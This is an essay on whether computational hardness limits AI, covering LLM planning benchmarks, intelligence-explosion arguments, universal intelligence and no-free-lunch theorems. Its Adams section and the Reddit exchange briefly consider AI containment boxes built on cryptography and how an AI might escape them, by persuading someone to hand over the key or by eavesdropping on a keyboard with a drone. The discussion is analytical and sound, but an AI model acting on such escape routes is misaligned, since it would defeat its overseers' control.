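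*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 tasks from older planning competitions. The best two, GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4%. They did well at moving blocks and running lifts but badly at mixing drinks and tidying a house, where they had to keep track of tools, glasses and obstacles. The tasks had been public for years, so Goebel and Zips couldn't tell whether the successes came from reasoning or memory.

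In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Its abstract reports a "complete accuracy collapse" once the puzzles became complex enough. Beyond a certain point, the models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had tokens to spare. Sikka and Sikka cite the study to support their argument. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, describes reasoning models as an attempt to rescue language models from their inherent limitations.

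Willison thought the study had received far too much attention. He pointed out that on one of its puzzles, the Towers of Hanoi, a model runs out of output tokens if there are enough discs. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, so at ten tokens per move the answer alone would fill about 330,000 tokens. A model could therefore understand the puzzle and still fail to write out the solution. But a shortage of tokens doesn't directly explain why the models reasoned less while they still had some left.

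Critics also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so failing to solve those puzzles was not an error.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *The illusion of “The Illusion of Thinking”*, raised a more basic objection. He doubts that a model's complexity limit is fixed, and he doesn't think a limit shows that a model isn't really reasoning. People also lose track of long puzzles when solving them in their heads.

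### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues, who had asked models to write heuristics, have since tested how well models plan on their own. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so no model could have memorised the plans. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps.

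Each model got one attempt per task. It received the PDDL description, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had no tools, so it couldn't run a program or call a planner. A task counted as solved only if a validator accepted the plan. For comparison, three leading classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

OpenAI's models improved steeply. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Corrêa and colleagues added in their 2026 revision of the paper, solved 245. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234.

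The table gives the results by domain. In the "disguised" columns, random strings replace all the names in the task.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
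| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (deliveries) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is small enough that another set of tasks might reverse it. Gemini did better than Scorpion Maidu in four domains and worse in the other four. The classical planners also have different strengths. LAMA, an older planner, was the best at Rovers, and DecStar was the best of the three at Childsnack and Spanner. Using the best classical planner for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, slightly more than Gemini solved.

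The models did best where the same few actions repeat, as in making sandwiches or tightening nuts. In the lift domain, a planner can simply fetch one passenger at a time and take each to the right floor, yet Gemini failed nine tasks. These tasks have up to 470 passengers, so the difficulty is probably in writing a very long plan without a mistake. The models can sometimes do this, and one of GPT-5's valid plans for the lift has 1,729 steps.

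### Disguised tasks and familiar strategies

Replacing the names does not affect a classical planner, which does not use their meanings, but a language model may rely on the meanings of words such as "load" or "truck". With the names replaced, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 about two-fifths fewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

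Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure. Sokoban, for example, still has an agent pushing things onto targets on a grid after everything is renamed. Memories of similar tasks may have helped in these four domains.

In the four domains it never recognised, Gemini solved 134 disguised tasks, compared with 141 undisguised ones. In the domains it did recognise, the total also fell by seven, from 104 to 97. If recognition had been the main reason for its success, Gemini should have done much worse on the disguised tasks in the domains it never recognised. This is good evidence that it wasn't just recalling familiar domains, though a model could use something it learned in training without naming it.

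In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the well-known, easy method of putting every block on the table before building any stacks. Testing a model on new tasks rules out memorised plans but not a remembered strategy. Human experts remember strategies too, and someone who applied this one correctly to hundreds of blocks would count as having planned.

Models can also write such a strategy as a program. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had a model write one Python program for each domain, meant to solve every task in that domain without searching. The model first described its strategy in *pseudocode*, a rough outline of a program. It then followed the outline on a few small tasks, a validator found the errors, and the model corrected the outline before writing the Python program.

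With the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved an average of 82% of the test tasks across 17 domains. In 14 domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test task. Stein and colleagues inspected these programs by hand and concluded that they work for every task the benchmark's generator can produce. So a model that nobody can prove correct wrote the kind of special-purpose planners Bylander expected, and they were simple enough for people to verify.

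### Cost and tools

The classical planners ran on one processor core and usually solved a task in seconds. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. The comparison therefore shows what each kind of system can do under its usual conditions, not which uses computation more efficiently. For a company that already has its task written in PDDL, a classical planner is the better choice.

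Banning tools makes the test cleaner, but the results then understate what models can do in practice. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) reports how two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, performed with and without tools. They had to convince a checking program that their answers to hard computational problems were right. Without other tools, each scored only two points, both from small test cases. With tools, all the leading models scored well, and the GPT models scored above 90% on problems in P. The results illustrate that even recent models are much weaker when they have to do every calculation in writing, although these weren't planning tasks.

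### Solved tasks and hard problems

Gemini produced 245 valid plans, so language models can plan, contrary to the title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper. Their narrower point, that a model's plans aren't guaranteed to be correct, still holds. Gemini failed on 115 tasks, and without a validator a user might not have known which ones.

The hardness theorems cover every instance a domain allows, so results on 45 instances from each domain don't affect them. The failures don't confirm the theorems either. Finding some plan is easy in theory for Rovers and PSPACE-complete for Sokoban, yet Gemini solved about a third of the tasks in each. *LLM Complexity* (2026) gives counterexamples to the related idea that models use more tokens on problems with a higher worst-case time complexity. How hard a task is for a language model evidently depends at least partly on something other than its worst-case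 complexity.

Scorpion Maidu, whose search returns only valid plans, solved almost as many tasks as Gemini, which offers no such guarantee. The number of tasks Gemini solved is therefore no sign that planning at this level requires giving up the guarantee. A better argument for giving it up is that one language model handled all eight domains, though nobody designed it for planning.

The study counted any valid plan as a solution. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans, and say they know of no method based purely on generating text that guarantees one. Gemini's Blocksworld strategy of first moving every block to the table can take nearly twice as many moves as necessary, but the validator would still accept the plan.

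## Whether hard problems limit intelligence in general

Tests of language models cover particular systems and tasks. A broader claim is that complexity theory limits every machine, including those not yet built. If the problems that matter are hard enough, a machine far more intelligent than people might gain little from its intelligence, or nobody might be able to design one.

### Designing better minds

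In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design an even more intelligent machine, which could do the same, and so on. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that machines could have human-level minds or better, but doubts that such an *intelligence explosion* would follow, because most interesting problems get much harder as they grow.

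Naam's example is chemistry. Calculating a molecule's exact behaviour is infeasible beyond a few electrons, so chemists use approximations, the fastest of which take time proportional to *N*², where *N* is the size of the system. Naam supposes that designing a mind of intelligence *N* likewise takes work proportional to *N*². An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one 40% more intelligent than itself. The next would gain only 19%, and later AIs would approach a limit of twice the first AI's intelligence.

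In a simple model, each generation has the same amount of time and does work proportional to its intelligence. Designing a mind of intelligence *N* takes *N*²/4 units of work, so a team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2. That AI does 2 units of work and can build one with an intelligence of 2.83. The following generations reach 3.36, 3.67 and 3.83. No generation passes 4, because an AI at that level does just enough work to design its equal.

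The ceiling of 4 holds only if the time and hardware stay fixed, and doubling either would raise it to 8. In the model, each generation also starts from scratch. If improving a design from *M* to *N* took only the difference, (*N*² − *M*²)/4, the levels would be 2, 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8, and they would keep rising by nearly 2 each time, with no ceiling but no explosion.

The analogy is also weak. In chemistry, *N* measures the size of a molecule, but nobody has a comparable unit for intelligence or knows how the work of designing a mind grows with its intelligence. Naam uses the notation of complexity theory, but no theorem supports his guess.

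He has better evidence from Intel, where tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores design processors that then help design the next ones. Performance has kept doubling in roughly the same time, so a feedback loop doesn't necessarily run away. However, Intel's engineers didn't become more intelligent with each generation of processors, and AI might change that part of the loop.

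Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) relies on measurements instead. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his evidence is OpenAI's report that its models, working without human help, completed only 86% of its shortest research tasks, which take a person less than 15 minutes. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he adds that running many agents in parallel speeds up research but helps much less with harder problems.

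In a report quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. According to Noahpinion, the outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had already identified the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue. Complexity theory doesn't give the size of those returns.

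### Hard problems as walls

In Pebblebed's *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues that no concept in mathematics or computer science matches "intelligence" closely enough to prove theorems about it. Hardness has an exact meaning and applies to every program, however clever. He wants anyone who proposes extreme measures against AI to support them with arguments as rigorous as those in complexity theory.

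Adams also thinks hard problems could be used to build "boxes that no intelligence can escape". These would work like cryptography, where reading a message without the key requires solving a hard problem. Even if nobody builds such boxes, he expects AI systems to run into natural hard problems everywhere, as people do.

Adams is right about ciphers, if the usual assumptions hold. But a box made of ciphers works only if the AI can't get out without breaking them, and it might persuade somebody to hand over the key. Adams admits that he has no general way of turning AI safety into cryptography. His point about definitions can also be used against his own argument. If "intelligence" has no technical meaning, no theorem can show that hardness limits intelligence in general, only that it limits what machines can do on a specified problem.

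### Searching for an intelligent program

A more pessimistic argument is that intelligent programs may be too hard to find. Suppose some measure rates the intelligence of every program. Finding the highest-rated program of *n* bits by trying them all takes 2ⁿ trials, and one might conjecture that no method does much better. If so, people could never design an intelligent program from scratch, and evolution must have found one by extraordinary luck. In an infinite universe, such luck would happen somewhere, and anybody able to ask about it would exist only there. The only practical way to build a more intelligent machine would be to start from the human brain.

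Nobody has proved this conjecture, and a proof would not settle whether hard problems limit intelligence in general. Engineers need only a program that is intelligent enough, not the most intelligent one of a given length, and some NP-hard problems have near-optimal answers that are easy to find. The Ingenia theorem was meant to prove that even a modest standard cannot feasibly be met, but its proof doesn't apply to human behaviour in particular.

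### Gwern's reply

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, sets out the reasoning that leads from hardness to the conclusion that AI will have little effect. Slightly shortened, its premises are:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard complexity classes.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than other agents can.
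4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he considers each of them questionable or false.

His objection to the first is that hardness theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case. In practice, people have found provably shortest tours through as many as 85,900 cities. For a world map with 1,904,711 cities, they have found a tour at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. Knowing something about the input can also allow a faster algorithm. Sorting a list of *n* items by comparison takes about *n* log *n* steps, but if the list contains only whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can sort it in about *n* steps by counting how often each number occurs.

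Another option is to change the problem. Warehouse robots have difficulty recognising their surroundings, so engineers put barcodes on the floor. Gwern also gives the example of the US National Security Agency. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the agency often obtained encrypted information by stealing keys, tapping cables or hacking the computers at either end instead of breaking the cipher. This is a good reply to Adams, because the agency read the messages even though the cipher was still hard to break.

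The third premise leaves out constant factors. Two machines may both need a number of steps proportional to 2ⁿ, but one may carry out each step a thousand times faster. Gwern also objects to Naam's assumption that resources are fixed, since a powerful agent can acquire more computers. He quotes an earlier version of Naam's post, in which an AI could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself, and points out that the AI could copy itself instead. In Naam's updated version the successor is 40% *more* intelligent, which avoids this objection.

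Against the fourth and fifth premises, Gwern argues that small advantages can have large effects. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, reached a rating of about 2882, and the best program of 2016 had 3358. The standard formula gives the program an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If every game ended in a win or a loss, the program would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The same effect occurs with smaller advantages. A player who wins 55% of games would win a match of 101 games about 84% of the time. Advantages can also compound, since an investor who earns 1% more than a rival each year will have about twice as much after 70 years.

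Gwern makes a similar point about brains. People have about 113 times as many neurons as cats. He suspects that each additional neuron contributed less than the one before, but people still went to the Moon and drove many other species to extinction.

All this shows that the argument is unsound as it stands, but not that every hard problem has a workaround. Finding good tours through 1.9 million cities doesn't help anyone guess a random key, and a small advantage matters less when there is no competitor. Gwern concludes that complexity theory offers "little guidance" about the abilities of people or machines, beyond showing that neither are omnipotent. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, claiming that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. That is too strong, and its author concedes in the comments that even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some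 ciphers.

### Problems that are hard in practice too

On Reddit, a complexity theorist with the username lazygraduatestudent only partly agreed with Gwern. The theorist wrote that the usual caveats about worst cases and constant factors are valid, but that many problems are hard in practice and there are theoretical reasons why they are hard. One example is predicting chaotic systems very accurately, which may include predicting how the world will respond to a political move.

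In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the present weather 1,000 times more accurately adds only about 20 days to the forecast. This limits any forecaster in practice, but the limit comes largely from imperfect measurement rather than computational complexity, because more computing power can't make up for missing data.

Gwern replied with a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones, so an AI that couldn't predict the weather might be able to change it. His opponent answered that some hard problems aren't unstable. Working out which side wins from a random Go position, and by how much, might be impossible even for a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy. But an AI can beat people at Go without doing this, because people can't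 do it either.

They also disagreed about ciphers. Suppose two people communicate by wire using devices that can only edit and encrypt text. lazygraduatestudent argued that a superintelligence would have to break the cipher or get physical access to a device, so people would know what to guard against. Gwern suggested that a drone could listen to the keyboard, and compared the advice to telling investors to buy low and sell high.

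The theorist pointed out that problems nobody designed to be hard can be harder than ciphers. A cipher has to be easy to decode for whoever holds the key. Few problems meet that condition, and natural problems don't have to. For example, scheduling an airline's flights for the highest revenue is NP-hard in most versions, but airlines are able to operate with schedules that are probably not the best possible.

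Both writers expect advanced AI to be better than people at most hard tasks but still unable to do some things. They disagree about how often the remaining limits would matter, and no theorem resolves this disagreement.

### What 1,000 times the computing power buys

Suppose a planner considers every possible sequence of actions, and each extra step of lookahead doubles the cost. Looking *d* steps ahead then costs 2ᵈ. Ten more steps multiply the cost by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so 1,000 times the computing power buys about ten more steps. With more options at each step, it buys fewer:

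| Options at each step | Extra steps from 1,000 times the power | Extra steps from 1,000,000 times the power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 35 (roughly the number of legal moves in a chess position) | 2 | 4 |

*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* uses this kind of reasoning to argue for a limit, remarking that people can double their computing power only so many times before they run out of money. If the first search costs a dollar and each further step doubles the cost, searching ten steps further costs about $1,000, twenty about $1 million and thirty about $1 billion.

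Even if 1,000 times the computing power lets a program look only ten steps further ahead, those steps can decide a game. Suppose a game contains a trap 15 steps ahead. A program that looks 22 steps ahead can set the trap before an opponent that looks 12 steps ahead can detect it. If the trap were 40 steps ahead, neither program would find it and the extra power would be wasted. For a task with no opponent, such as packing a suitcase, looking further ahead may not improve the result.

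Better heuristics can achieve more than extra hardware. A program that can examine a million positions, with ten options at each step, can look six steps ahead. If a heuristic safely discards half of the options, the program can look between eight and nine steps ahead on the same computer. Without the heuristic, looking that far ahead would take nearly 400 times the computing power.

Better algorithms can also reduce the growth rate. If OpenAI's announced disproof of the exponential time hypothesis is right, the time needed to solve 3-SAT could grow by a factor of only 1.001 for each extra variable. A computer 1,000 times faster could then handle about 6,900 more variables in the same time, instead of ten, although such an algorithm might have a constant factor too large for practical use.

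The size of the task also matters. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* gives the example of eight errands around a city and says that checking whether a route can be improved takes exponential time. But eight stops have only 40,320 possible orders, which a phone can check in a fraction of a second. The growth becomes a problem for a delivery company with hundreds of stops, but only if it insists on the best possible route. The author largely accepts Gwern's objections and describes complexity as a "soft limit" in some circumstances.

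### The argument from human existence

A common reply to claims of impossibility is that human intelligence exists, so no theorem can prove it impossible. This reply is correct but limited. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts and has to react within seconds, so any proof that human-level intelligence requires more time or energy must contain a false assumption, probably about what people can do.

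If everything that matters in the brain is computable with reasonable resources, the existence of humans shows that human-level AI is possible. The argument needs a premise like this to show that a *computer* could match people, and Penrose would reject it because he denies that a computer could simulate a brain.

Van Rooij and colleagues agree that a human-like program exists, but argue that nobody can feasibly find it by learning from data. *10 quick takes about AGI* replies that evolution sets an upper limit on the difficulty, because blind trial and error was enough to produce human intelligence. That limit is very high, since evolution operated across a whole planet for billions of years. One commenter objected that evolution's success shows that intelligence is possible, not that it is easy to find. The author answered that most of the important steps probably happened in the last few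 million years, and that engineers have designed engines and processors that evolution never produced.

Evolution's success in producing intelligence may also be misleading, because anyone who considers the question must come from a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Another commenter in the Reddit discussion pointed out that octopuses, dolphins and crows are fairly intelligent too. These animals are only distantly related, which suggests that at least some intelligence isn't a fluke. lazygraduatestudent accepted this as evidence but thought this selection effect might still account for part of it.

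We also can't infer anything from human existence about levels of intelligence far above our own. Chess and Go programs show that people are not at the limit in those games, and a data centre can be much larger than a brain. But neither fact shows how much further intelligence in general can go, or how many resources each improvement would require.

### Universal intelligence

A theorem about the limits of intelligence requires a mathematical definition of intelligence. Adams thinks attempts to write one have failed, but in 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that people can prove theorems about. It measures how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments.

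In their model, an environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The rewards in each environment add up to at most 1. For an agent *A*, the *universal intelligence* is

Υ(*A*) = Σ 2^(−K(*E*)) × V(*A*, *E*),

where the sum covers every computable environment *E*. V(*A*, *E*) is the total reward that *A* can expect in *E*, and K(*E*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *E*. Simple environments count for more, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

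Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5. An agent that earns 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 scores about 0.54, so it counts as slightly more intelligent.

AIXI, the idealised agent that plans using Solomonoff induction, gets the highest possible score. No program can compute all of its choices, so on this definition no machine can be perfectly intelligent. But programs can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, because only finitely many environments have more than a negligible weight, and in each of them nearly all the reward comes within some finite time. A finite table of AIXI's actions for every history up to that time would therefore score almost as well. The table would be enormous and nobody knows how to compute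 it, but incomputability alone doesn't limit machines to any score below the maximum.

The measure also doesn't account for how long an agent takes to act, so hardness theorems don't directly apply to it. If it had a time limit, every agent would lose points in environments that require breaking ciphers or solving large satisfiability problems. This would lower the highest possible score, but one agent could still score much higher than another.

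Hutter also designed a computable version of AIXI, called AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs of up to *l* bits and allows each *t* steps per action. A program qualifies only if AIXI*tl* finds a proof, within a length limit, that the program never overestimates its future reward. AIXI*tl* then follows the qualifying program with the highest reward estimate. It does at least as well as any qualifying program, but it rejects even an excellent program if it can't find such a proof.

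AIXI*tl* needs time proportional to *t* × 2ˡ for each action, which is hopelessly slow even for programs of 100 bits. But this is the running time of one very general method, and it doesn't follow that every intelligent agent must be this slow.

Universal intelligence scores also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, some language gives it nearly the highest possible score. It is therefore hard to derive a limit on real machines from a theorem about universal intelligence without a reason to prefer one language.

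### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems give every possible problem equal weight, and they apply to search as well as learning. In a 1997 paper, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well on average over every possible assignment of values to a finite set of candidates.

Suppose each of three boxes, A, B and C, contains either a prize or nothing. There are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens A and then B finds a prize in six of them, as does someone who opens A and then, if A is empty, C. No strategy with two tries does better when all arrangements are equally likely, because the contents of the opened boxes then reveal nothing about the others. If one knows that A is always empty, it is better to start with B or C.

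The AI researcher François Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem in 2017 to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that the real world is highly structured. Natural selection never prepared people for the Moon, but they can function there because past experience still helps them predict what will happen. They would do badly in a universe whose future had no describable relation to its past, but the real universe is not like that.

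MIRI's argument is the stronger one here. Nearly all the assignments that the theorem averages over have no pattern. Of the assignments that take a million bits to write out in full, fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. The theorem therefore shows that no method does better than the others on average across problems that are almost all random. Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments the most weight, and some agents are much more intelligent than others on that measure. Whether general intelligence is possible thus depends on which problems "general" includes.

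A theorem that limits useful machines would have to use a definition of intelligence that people meet, such as doing well on the tasks they care about within a reasonable time. It would also have to show that no machine can do much better than people on those tasks. Nobody has described the tasks precisely enough to attempt such a proof.

### The unsupported step in each argument

The table refers to the three steps of the usual inference: (1) modelling a capability as a formal problem, (2) showing that the problem is hard, and (3) drawing a conclusion about minds or machines. The last two arguments are against a limit, and for these the table gives the step where their reply falls short.

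| Argument | Unsupported step | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Planning is PSPACE-complete, so good planners must run intractable algorithms | 3 | Evidence that good planners solve every instance |
| The Ingenia theorem shows that nobody can feasibly learn a human-like program from data | 1 | A proof that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions |
| A psychological theory has people solving an NP-hard problem, so it must be wrong | 3 | Evidence that the hard instances occur often enough to matter |
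| Lucas and Penrose: mathematicians can see truths that no machine can prove, so minds aren't machines | 1 | A reason to think that mathematicians can know their methods are sound |
| Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem limits AI on everyday tasks | 3 | Evidence that everyday tasks depend on the system's own answers |
| Legg's theorem shows that intelligence needs unprovable algorithms | 1 | A reason why intelligence requires learning every sequence up to some complexity |
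| Sikka and Sikka: language models must fail at tasks that need too many steps | 2 | A bound on the whole response, not just one token |
| Naam: better minds are too hard to design for an intelligence explosion | 2 | A measurement of how the difficulty grows, and a reason to keep resources fixed |
| Adams: hard problems will box in any AI | 3 | A reason why the AI can't reach its goal another way |
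| Finding an intelligent program takes exponential time | 2 | A proof, for programs that are merely intelligent enough |
| AIXI is incomputable, so machines can't be highly intelligent | 3 | A reason why high intelligence requires the maximum score |
| The no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence | 1 | A reason to give every possible problem equal weight |
| Gwern: there are ways round hardness, so it won't stop AI | 3 | Evidence that one of them works for the task in question |
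| Human intelligence exists, so people can build machines that match or exceed it | 3 | Evidence that brains are computable, that finding such a design is affordable and that higher levels are possible |
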